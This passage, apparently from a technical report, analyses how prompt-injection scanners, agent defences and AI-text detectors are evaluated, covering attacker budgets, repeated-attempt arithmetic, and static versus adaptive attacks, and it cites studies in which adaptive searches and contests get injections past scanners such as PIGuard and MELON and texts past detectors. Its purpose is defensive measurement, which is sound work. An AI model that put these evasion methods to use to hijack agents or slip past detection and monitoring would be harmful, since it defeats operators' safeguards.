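Human effort is the hardest part of the attacker's budget to specify. An evaluator can report how many people took part, how long they worked, how skilled they were and what they stood to win. The contest that CAISI helped analyse had more than 400 participants and 250,000 attempts, and participants broke every model at least once. They made roughly 600 attempts each on average, but the average is not very informative because skill varies widely, and ten attempts by an expert may achieve more than a thousand by a beginner.

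Published evaluations cover a very wide range of budgets:

| Evaluation or method | Feedback | Queries or attempts per test case |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | None | 1 |
| Biswas's rewriter | Scanner's score | 4 |
| CAISI's repeated attempts | None, same attack each time | 25 |
| BrowseSafe-Adapt | What the agent did | 64 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Score and visible output | 320 |
| GCG | Full internal access | 256,000 |

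The last column mixes preparation with final attempts because the evaluations count different things. GCG's figure is 800 times that of Kurakin and colleagues, but that doesn't make the attack 800 times as strong. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

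If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 5%, 25 attempts succeed 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72% of the time. But an average of 5% need not mean that every test case has a 5% chance. Suppose that half the cases succeed at 10% per attempt and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but 25 attempts now succeed in ½ × (1 − 0.9²⁵) = 46% of cases. At the extreme, the attack might always work on 5% of cases and never on the rest, and then repetition gains nothing:

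| Attempts | Every case at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% | 5% of cases at 100%, the rest at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 25 | 72% | 46% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

If a benchmark published only the first row, readers could not tell these three systems apart. When attempts are independent, the column with equal chances is the worst for the defender, because any variation in chances between cases lowers the figures in the later rows.

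Published results show how large the spread can be. The last column of the next table applies the formula to the success rate per attempt, as if every case had the same chance:

| Target and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Success within all attempts | Prediction from equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo goals | 25 | 57% | 80% | ~100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
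| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | ~100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |

The first row comes from CAISI, which repeated each attack 25 times. The next two come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's February 2026 system card. The rest come from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic also tested its competitors' models.

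Every observed figure is below the prediction, so in all these tests some cases were much harder than others. The formula is close for Opus 4.5 at 10 attempts but far off at 100, presumably because the attacker had by then succeeded on the easy cases and was mostly failing on hard ones. Extrapolating from the first-attempt rate would have greatly overestimated the risk from a persistent attacker, while using 4.7% as that risk would have underestimated it.

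Some of these percentages rest on very few scenarios. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later card lists 14 scenarios in its computer-use test. If the February test used the same number, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 92%. Repeating each scenario 200 times doesn't narrow that interval.

### Counting attempts or scenarios

The Opus 5 card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These measures can give different impressions of the gap between models. In Anthropic's browser test, which has 129 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and those on Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.93%, a fourfold difference. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. The attacker's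 successes against Opus 5, about 48 in total, all came from those 11 scenarios, where the attack worked nearly half the time on average.

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one scenario. A developer who saw only the overall rate of 0.54% might mistakenly look for a slight weakness across all scenarios.

Counting scenarios has a drawback too, because one lucky attempt is enough to count a scenario as broken. When Anthropic switched on its injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the share of coding attacks that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The probes are unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the rise is probably noise.

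Allowing more attempts doesn't make an attack adaptive. Anthropic's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark draws on a fixed list of 1,130 attacks that people wrote against other models. An attacker who gets fifteen attempts takes them all from this list and doesn't revise the attacks between attempts.

An attacker who revises can do better than the formula predicts. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries. If attacks had continued to succeed at the same rate in the remaining scenarios, it would have resisted in 74% after 320 queries, but it resisted in only 66%. The sample is small, but one plausible explanation is that the agents learned from their failures faster than they ran out of easy scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 34% to 10%, almost exactly what a constant rate predicts.

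The curve relating success rate to number of samples can change shape with the kind of attack. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules. The success rate grew slowly, following a polynomial in the number of samples, when the prompt contained no adversarial text, but could grow exponentially when it did. An evaluator therefore can't measure a few points under one kind of attack and assume the same curve holds for another.

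This is a strong reason to publish attack success at several budgets, but few developers do. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta gave no such breakdown. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since published results at two budgets for four Gemini models.

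### Whether to cap the budget

Nasr and colleagues argue against a low cap. They give the attacker ample computing because they want to learn whether a defence works at all, and they leave how efficiently someone could break it to later research. When the budget is small, a failed attack could mean either that the defence works or that the attacker ran out of time. A developer could also choose a budget that makes their own product look good.

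They accept that some systems, such as encryption, are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than any existing technology can provide. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no comparable security.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune to injections, and that it aims to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex. If every defence eventually fails, a test with no cap on the attacker's budget gives them all the same score, which doesn't help operators choose one. Kurakin and colleagues found some of this convergence at 320 queries, where Gemini 3.6 Flash and all three open-weight models resisted in 1% of scenarios.

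Their results also allow a rough estimate of how many queries a successful attack takes. The attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34 scenarios, 13 of them within 150 queries, and used all 320 queries on each of the other 66. That is an average of 715 to 876 queries per successful attack. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives 77 to 231. An operator could multiply these figures by the price of a query, add the cost of running the attacking model, and compare the total with what a successful attack would be worth.

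The right range of query budgets depends on the attacker. An attack is no use to a student if it takes longer than writing the essay themselves, so a test with ten queries may be realistic. A spammer can reuse a good rewriting method on thousands of posts, which justifies using far more queries to find one.

Anthropic calls its tests "deliberately permissive" because the attacker tunes attacks on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection every time they try. That is a fair point about a company's private system, but a weaker one about a product on general sale, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practice on their own account. The coding test is also less permissive in one respect, because the attacker trained on earlier models before attacking the new ones. Someone who could tune attacks on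 Opus 5 itself might break it in more than 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues are right about what a developer may claim, since surviving a test with a capped budget is no evidence of security beyond the cap. But their approach doesn't tell operators how large a budget an attacker needs to evade the detector. Measuring from one attempt up to a budget where the attacker's success rate levels off would meet both needs, but it would make the evaluation more expensive. If the money for testing runs out first, the developer can report the largest budget tested and make no claim about larger ones.

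### A reporting template

A report of the attacker's budget should also describe the target and the attacker's goal. In Kurakin and colleagues' main test, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only about 11% of the time when GLM-5.3 attacked with 150 queries. In a side test, GLM-5.3 had 25 queries and succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The side test had a smaller budget, but it also had Google's external defences on and used AgentDojo's openly malicious goals. The main test used harmless goals, such as logging a reading in a health app. The two results are not enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

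The template below covers these points, with Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attack on Gemini 4 Argon as the example:

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Version, settings and safeguards | Gemini 4 Argon, high reasoning effort, external defences off |
| False alarms | Threshold and false-positive rate of any detector | No detector in use |
| Goal | What counts as success | One unrelated tool call with almost exactly the right arguments |
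| Knowledge | What the attacker has at the start | Approaches that worked on an older Gemini model |
| Feedback | What each query returns | A score and the visible output, without the reasoning |
| Preparation | Queries made before the test, and on which system | Repeated runs against an older Gemini model |
| Queries and attempts | Limits per case, and whether lessons carry over | 320 queries per scenario, any success counts, library frozen |
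| Computing and money | Attacking system and its cost | 16 agents running Gemini 4 Argon |
| Human effort | People, hours and skill | Automated search |
| Edits | What the attacker may change | Text added at one place in a tool's output |
| Result | Success at several budgets, with the number of cases | 13% at 150 queries and 34% at 320, over 100 scenarios |

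## Why a fixed attack set overstates robustness

RAID's attacker alters each text once and gets no feedback, which is about the smallest attack budget possible. A detector that does well against this attacker may do much worse against someone who can see the result and try again. Part of the reason is logical and applies to every detector, but the size of the drop has to be measured. For injection scanners, it has usually been large.

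### The worst case and the tested case

Someone who wants to get an essay past a detector needs only one rewrite to work. If the attacker is free to choose the rewrite, the detector reliably catches a text only if it flags every valid rewrite within the attacker's budget. Worst-case detection is the share of texts for which it does this.

Call the target texts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *V*(*x*) be the set of valid rewrites of *x* within the budget. Let *d*(*y*) be 1 if the detector flags text *y* at its fixed threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Worst-case detection is then

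$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{y\in V(x_i)} d(y)$$

A static test chooses one rewrite *a*(*x*) of each text in advance and measures

$$D_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(a(x_i)\big)$$

The minimum of a set is never larger than any of its members, so

$$W\le D_a\qquad\text{if } a(x_i)\in V(x_i)\text{ for every }i$$

The two sides are equal only if the detector catches every other valid rewrite of the texts it caught in the test. Averaging the rates for several alterations doesn't help, because each rate is at least as high as *W*.

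A detector's score on a fixed attack set is guaranteed to be at least as high as its worst-case score only if the tested rewrites are valid. Missing an invalid rewrite, such as one of DIPPER's garbled paraphrases at PAN, lowers the fixed-set score but not the worst-case score, so the fixed-set score can end up too low. A developer whose product did badly on such a test can fairly object. Even when all the rewrites are valid, a good score establishes only that the worst case is no better.

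The inequality shows that a fixed attack set can overstate robustness, but not by how much. A detector that recognised machine-written text whatever its wording would have no such error. The error is large only if the tested rewrites are much easier to catch than the ones attackers end up using. That is plausible, because developers train detectors on known attacks and buyers choose detectors by their scores on those attacks, while attackers act after the detector is in use.

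### The worst of eleven alterations

The gap can be sizeable even within a fixed list. In the 2025 shared task, Pangram's detector caught 97.7% of machine texts overall. Dugan and colleagues applied all eleven of RAID's alterations to every machine text, so it makes sense to ask how many texts Pangram caught in all eleven versions. They don't report that figure, but their rates for the separate alterations put limits on it:

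| Alteration | Caught (%) | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91.6 | 8.4 |
| Look-alike characters | 91.9 | 8.1 |
| Synonym swap | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Article deletion | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| Misspelling | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternative spelling | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Number swap | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Paragraph breaks | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Case swap | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Extra spaces | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Zero-width spaces | 99.3 | 0.7 |
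| Sum of misses | | 27.0 |

A text that Pangram caught in every version is one that it caught when paraphrased, so the share can't exceed 91.6%. It reaches that limit if every text that Pangram missed under some other alteration was also one that it missed under paraphrase. At the other extreme, Pangram might never have missed the same text twice. The misses would then add up to 27.0% of the texts, which leaves 73.0%:

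$$100\%-27.0\%=73.0\%\ \le\ \text{share caught in all eleven versions}\ \le\ 91.6\%$$

Neither limit appears in the paper. Both are arithmetic on its published rates. (The eleven rates average 97.5%, and the official 97.7% fits if unaltered text, at 99.3%, counts as a twelfth group.)

The true figure is probably above the bottom of the range. Pangram missed 0.7% of unaltered texts and also 0.7% under each of the four mildest alterations, which suggests that it missed the same few difficult texts each time. If that 0.7% is common to all eleven versions, the sum counts it eleven times instead of once. Removing the ten extra counts lowers the misses to 20.0% and raises the lower limit to 80.0%.

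A weaker detector's overall detection rate can be nearly useless as a guide to its worst case. Binoculars caught 71.3% of texts overall but only 37.7% of those with look-alike characters, so the share of texts it caught in all eleven versions is at most 37.7%. Its miss rates across the eleven versions add up to 316%, so that share could be as low as zero.

The attacker in this calculation needs at most eleven queries per text, one for each version, and sees only a yes or no from the detector. This attacker cannot combine alterations or invent new ones, so the worst case over all valid rewrites is lower still, as long as RAID's versions are valid.

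RAID's maintainers could replace these limits with exact figures just by grouping the scores by source, since entrants submit a score for every text. Shi and colleagues already score injections this way across four of AgentDojo's built-in attacks.

### Training on known attacks

Entrants in the shared task had the code for every alteration in the test. Developers of injection scanners and hardened agents are in much the same position, since they train on known injections and then test on others from the same few families.

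He and colleagues measured how well such training carries over, using an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained one version only on fixed attacks, which made it slightly more resistant in both of their tests. Fixed attacks from families outside the training data succeeded against it 26.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% against the untrained model. An automated search that revised its injections succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% against the untrained model.

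In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues tried to remedy this by having an automated attacker generate the training examples. Attacks like those in the training data became less successful, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. A benchmark with many attacks may therefore have little variety.

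Choosing a detector by its score has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the test. In RAID's 2024 results, Originality caught more than 96% of both paraphrased and synonym-swapped texts, but only 4.9% of texts with zero-width spaces. A school that had compared detectors only on paraphrases and synonym swaps would have bought Originality, and a student who looked up the rest of the results would then have inserted zero-width spaces. GPTZero's detection rates for paraphrases, synonyms, look-alike characters and zero-width spaces were all between 61.0% and 66.2%. It would have lost the school's comparison, but it was the better choice against a student who could pick an attack after the school had picked a detector.

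### Twelve defences, tested again

The most thorough evidence about attackers who choose their attack after seeing the defence comes from Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The defences included adding instructions to the prompt, retraining the model, putting a scanner in front of it, and relying on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, the researchers picked the kind of attack most likely to work and adapted it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

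Four of the defences were injection scanners. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries and received the scanner's score and verdict after each one. They also ran one of AgentDojo's built-in attacks for comparison. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The median covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

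| Scanner | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 0 | 56 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 0 | 75 |
| ProtectAI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 0 | 49 |

The static attack never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro when PIGuard was in place, but the search found a working injection in 71% of scenarios. Each of those injections got past the scanner and made the agent act, so it was a valid rewrite by the strictest standard. PIGuard's worst-case detection rate across all scenarios is therefore at most 29%, and the rate for each of the other three scanners is 10% or less.

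On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack was useless for comparing scanners because it never succeeded, even against the agent with no scanner. A developer testing any of the four products could have mistakenly credited it with that 0% success rate. The search attack succeeded more often against ProtectAI (81%) than against the agent with no scanner (75%), but the scanner is unlikely to have helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues excluded some goals from ProtectAI's figures because the scanner had removed the data the attacker was after, and they report that the search varies a lot between runs.

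The PIGuard scanner cut the search's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 29 percentage points and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the extra resistance would survive if someone adjusted the scanner to an acceptable false-positive rate. Their study doesn't compare scanners at a fixed false-positive rate under an adaptive attack, which would settle the question.

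Knowing the design of a defence also helps the attacker. MELON, one of the defences that rely on a secret, runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON and in 95% when the attacking model had information about how it worked.

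### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the automated search, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counts as solved if any one of up to several hundred people solved it, whereas the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. It is fairer to say that the search performed about as well as a dedicated participant and that a crowd did better than either. Still, the search's failure in 31% of scenarios does not show that those scenarios are safe, because people broke all of them.

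The models in that study date from 2025. When Kurakin and colleagues used the same 80 scenarios in November 2026, an existing attack from a public toolkit broke 2 and their own adaptive attack broke 6. Adaptation still seems to help, but with counts this small the difference could be due to chance.

### Static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo

In June 2026, He and colleagues published a comparison of static and adaptive attacks on seven defences. They used AgentDojo with two small open models and took the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

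Adaptation explains only part of that gap. The static attacks ran on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 because of their cost, and He and colleagues deliberately picked cases in which the undefended agent was already vulnerable. Success rates would have been higher on those 40 cases even if the attacks had been no better. Taking the best of six attacks, each measured on 40 cases, also tends to select one that scored high by chance. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have removed most of the doubt.

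Their averages over all attacks are more informative, because every defence in the adaptive columns faced the same cases. These are the attack success rates for five of the seven defences, in percent:

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, static | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 2.5 | 18.8 |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
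| MELON | 3.9 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 14.6 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 27.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 7.1 |

On both models, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the seven under static attacks and the highest under adaptive attacks. Its adaptive rates are no better than those of an agent with no defence. MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to ignore injected instructions, has almost the same static score as PIGuard, so static results would not distinguish the two, but it kept most of its advantage under adaptive attacks.

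The undefended agent's average hardly changed between static and adaptive attacks, despite the easier cases, so several of the adaptive attacks must have been fairly weak in general. They did well against PIGuard because they could find wording it doesn't recognise. He et al. attribute this to the design of such scanners, which judge whether a text resembles known injections but don't check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request.

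### The case for testing ordinary attackers

Plenty of real attackers don't adapt. Many students paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, and the injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real web pages rarely worked on current agents until someone revised them. Nasr and colleagues accept that scanners have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. If a static set resembles the attacks an operator receives, the detection rate on that set is a sensible estimate of the share of incoming attacks the detector will stop.

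The share of attacks a detector stops can be a poor guide to the harm it prevents. Suppose that 1,000 injections reach a company's agent, of which 990 are copies of known ones and 10 come from an attacker who adapts. The scanner catches 97% of the copies and 29% of the adapted injections, so it misses about 30 copies and 7 adapted injections. Its overall detection rate is 96%, close to the static score. But if only one in a hundred of the missed copies works on the agent, while all of the missed adapted injections do, the company can expect 0.3 successful attacks from the copies and 7 from the attacker who adapts. These numbers are invented, but attackers who adapt keep the injections that work, so missed adapted injections are likely to succeed more often than missed copies wherever the agent itself resists old attacks.

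Students also don't need technical skill to use rewrites adapted to detectors. A student who has never heard of a false-positive rate can pay for a service whose developers test their rewrites against the popular detectors.

The objection is strongest when each attack does about the same small amount of harm. A company filtering machine-written text out of a web collection loses little if a few determined writers evade the filter, so a static set drawn from recent web text would suit it well. This reasoning doesn't extend to RAID's mixture, which gives equal weight to eleven selected alterations without claiming that attackers use them equally often.

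### When an attack search fails

An adaptive test also gives only an upper limit on worst-case detection. This limit is usually tighter than a static test's, but how tight depends on the skill of whoever ran the search. A search that finds no successful attack is therefore hard to interpret.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained agents to respond to a poisoned tool output as the original model would have responded to the clean one. On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried *PISmith*, which trains a language model to write injections against a particular target. PISmith had already broken leading defences across 13 benchmarks and outperformed seven other attack methods. For most combinations of model and defence in the RAISED study, however, it never succeeded, so it had no successful attacks to learn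 from. Dhouib and colleagues wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and limited their claims to static attacks.

Comparing an adaptive search with the static list can reveal this kind of failure. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the list, so a competent search should do at least as well. On the same Gemma model, static attacks succeeded 34.1% of the time against prompt sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's task after each tool output. A search that finds no successful attacks against a defence this weak is faulty.

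PromptArmor is the best-known scanner to have survived an adaptive test by its own developers. Shi and colleagues used an automated method called AgentVigil, which revises attack templates according to how often they succeed. They ran it once against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent and once against the same agent with PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run. The table shows how both sets performed, in percent:

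| Templates developed against | Success on undefended agent | Missed by PromptArmor | Success with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The undefended agent | 70.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| The agent with PromptArmor | 37.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The search had a success rate of only 0.3%, but it seems to have learned very little about evading PromptArmor. The templates developed against PromptArmor got past it less often than those developed without it. They were also worse at hijacking the undefended agent than AgentDojo's four built-in attacks, which together succeeded in 54.5% of cases. The experiment is fair evidence that PromptArmor resists this method with this amount of effort, but it doesn't rule out that a better search could succeed.

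*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) later reported a similar result. It selected cases from an existing benchmark and generated new ones with different combinations of properties. None of the original cases worked on a recent model, with or without a defence. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 7.5% with PromptArmor. The percentages suggest about 40 cases, so only three attacks would have succeeded against PromptArmor. These attacks were unfamiliar but not adapted to PromptArmor, yet they did better than the search that was supposed to adapt to it.

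A search can also fail by stopping too soon. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest of the defences that depend on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. An evaluator who had stopped at 200 would have reported them as unbroken. Filtering the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly without changing what the model must output for the attack to succeed, which may be why a check on the output is harder to evade.

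He et al.'s own defence has also held up so far. It trains the agent to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful of six adaptive attacks succeeded in three of 40 cases (7.5%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 20%, and only the defence's designers had tried to break it.

### Reproducing an adaptive test

Adaptive tests are harder to rerun than static sets because the outcome of a search depends on the attacking model, the budget, the random seed and the judgement of the people who set it up. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure and chose attacks to suit each defence. This makes it hard to build a leaderboard from such results. Cost is another obstacle, as He and colleagues' 40 cases show.

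Difficulty in reproducing a test matters much more when attacks fail than when they succeed. Anyone with the same agent and scanner can confirm that an injection works by running the text a few times. A claim that nothing worked can't be confirmed this way, because another team would have to repeat the whole search and might be better at it. A developer whose product has been broken therefore has a weak defence in saying that the test is hard to reproduce, but readers have good reason to doubt a developer who reports that every attack failed in such a test.

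Releasing the attack software, the budget and the texts that evaded detection removes much of the difficulty. Nasr and colleagues also ask developers to make their defences easy for outsiders to query and to spend some time trying to break them by hand before publishing, because designers often know best where the weak points are.

### What static sets are still good for

A static set can show that a detector is not robust without an adaptive test. If the rewrites are valid, a score of 40% means that worst-case detection is at most 40%. When the budget is limited, it makes sense to run the static set first and use adaptive tests only on detectors that pass.

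Static sets are also better for measuring how much a defence interferes with users' tasks. Dhouib and colleagues found that Meta's PromptGuard 2 cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%, but also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. Static attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against their own method and 1.1% against SecAlign++, an earlier training method. With no attack, their agent completed 83.5% of tasks and the SecAlign++ agent 77.3%, a difference that an adaptive attacker could not change.

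Developers can use a fixed list to check that an update hasn't reintroduced an old weakness, much as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. Texts that evaded the detector in adaptive attacks belong on this list. Once a developer has trained against them, though, they are no different from other known attacks, and a perfect score on them shows only that the old weaknesses are fixed.

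## Evaluations in which detector builders and attackers compete

An adaptive search is a hard test of a detector, but another team can't easily repeat it. A contest is a compromise in which some teams write detectors, others write texts to get past them, and the organisers keep both. The Voight-Kampff task, held every year since 2024, works this way.

PAN and ELOQUENT run the task together at CLEF, a European conference built around shared evaluations. PAN collects the detectors, while ELOQUENT, a lab that evaluates language models, collects machine-written texts meant to pass as human. The organisers, Bevendorff and colleagues, call the two sides builders and breakers.

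The organisers choose human texts of a few hundred words, have ChatGPT summarise each one, and give the breakers only the summaries. Each breaker team generates a text of about 500 words from every summary. The builders submit their detectors as sealed software, which the organisers run without an internet connection on both the human originals and the breakers' texts.

### What each side knows

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* lists 7 May as that year's deadline for detectors, while ELOQUENT planned to accept texts until the end of May. Builders therefore could not adjust their detectors after seeing that year's attacks. The breakers never had access to the detectors, but they knew a good deal about them because PAN releases training data and most builders publish a description of their detector after the contest. A breaker can build a copy of the previous year's winner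 and practise on it without limit.

Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, describe training a language model to write texts that a smaller version of the 2025 winning detector would classify as human-written. The share of texts that evaded this smaller detector rose from 1.5% to 98.5%, but their two entries came sixth and seventh in the contest.

Breakers can therefore practice without limit on stand-in detectors, but they get no feedback from the real ones and only one final attempt with each text. This budget is far larger than that of RAID's attacker, but smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search, which received the scanner's score after every query. Builders and breakers adapt to each other only between editions, when builders train on the previous year's attacks and breakers study the previous year's detectors.

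### From pairs to single texts

In 2024, every test case was a pair of texts, one human and one machine-written, and the detector had to pick the human one. Bevendorff and colleagues had ranked seven versions of the detection problem by difficulty and started with this one, the easiest. Most of the 30 submitted detectors scored the two texts separately and compared the scores, so a detector could win that year without a usable threshold. The share of pairs that such a detector gets right is essentially its AUROC, calculated on texts about the same subject.

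The organisers tested the detectors on 70 collections. Five came through ELOQUENT, including one the organisers had made, and the other 65 were variants of a set of 2021 news articles. The winner had a mean score of 0.995 on the ordinary news texts and 0.924 across all 70. Cutting the texts to 35 words lowered scores the most. A program that only compared the lengths of the two texts had an AUROC of 0.61, so length still helped identify the right answer even though the organisers had trimmed each pair to similar lengths.

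In 2025 the organisers moved straight to the hardest version, in which the detector gets a single text and has to decide whether a machine wrote it, as a teacher would. When detectors chose between paired texts, a wrong choice meant both missing a machine text and suspecting a human one. Using single texts separates these two errors.

The change in format makes it hard to compare the two years. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, write that the error rate on the most successful attack rose about thirteenfold, from 0.049 to 0.654. They credit better attacks, but some of the rise could come from the harder format. The official figure for 2025 is also lower, at 0.626. The organisers corrected a scoring error after an earlier draft of their report, so 0.654 may be the old figure.

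### The 2025 results

Twenty-four teams submitted detectors in 2025. The best had a mean score of 0.989, and the best baseline, a simple classifier that counts short sequences of words, scored 0.922. Only seven entries ranked above the baseline, not counting one that is probably the same program, since its scores match the baseline's in every column.

On the hardest set of attacking texts, the average error score was 0.626. It would be easy to conclude that the best detector fell from 99% to 37%, but the two figures measure different things:

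| | 0.989 | 0.626 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | The winner | Average of all participating detectors |
| Texts | Eleven parts of the test set, human and machine | One breaker team's machine texts |
| Measure | Average of five measures | Error on one measure, C@1 |
| Higher is better for | The builder | The breaker |

C@1 is accuracy with an allowance for texts that a detector leaves unclassified. The breakers' texts make up one of the eleven parts, so even a bad result on them would lower a detector's overall score only slightly. Most detectors scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on that part. Bevendorff and colleagues say that the winning detector also did well there, but they don't give its score on the hardest set, so readers can't compare the best attack with the best detector.

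Their report is also inconsistent about the number of attacking sets. The summary gives 13 sets of 22 texts, but the section on the breakers gives 10, with results for each. The test set contains 285 of these texts. Thirteen full sets would make 286 and ten would make 220, so the detectors probably ran on 13 sets, one of them a text short. The report doesn't explain why results for the other three are missing.

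### Few texts and few attackers

In a set of 22 texts, each text accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The two most successful attacks had error scores of 0.626 and 0.618, too close to tell which was better. Averaging over two dozen detectors doesn't help much, because they were all tested on the same 22 texts. Two of the human originals also come from the same 1879 book about bathing.

The 22 human originals are also too few to measure false positives, since even a detector that flagged none of them could have a true false-positive rate of up to 13%. Detectors wrongly flagged these texts 15% of the time on average. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and a 2025 introduction to language models, but if every detector had flagged both and no others, the rate would have been only 9%. At least one detector had a false-positive rate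 of 100%, so it must have flagged the other 20 as well.

Few of the breaker teams that register take part. Three of 35 did in 2024, and five of 49 did in 2025. The strength of the attacks therefore depends heavily on which teams take part, and in a year without a skilled breaker, every detector would look robust. Bevendorff and colleagues are considering keeping the contest open all year so that teams can submit when they are ready.

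The organisers asked for texts that cover the points in each summary, but the 2025 report doesn't describe any check that the texts did so, and a text that left out half of the summary could still have counted as a success. Tommasel and Rodriguez found that the texts that evaded their practice detector were shorter and simpler than the base model's and had a smaller vocabulary.

### Ranking without a fixed false-positive rate

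PAN publishes each detector's false-positive rate but leaves it out of the ranking. Each detector also sets its own threshold, because a score above 0.5 counts as "machine". These are some of the 2025 results:

| Detector | Mean score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko (1st) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Liu (3rd) | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
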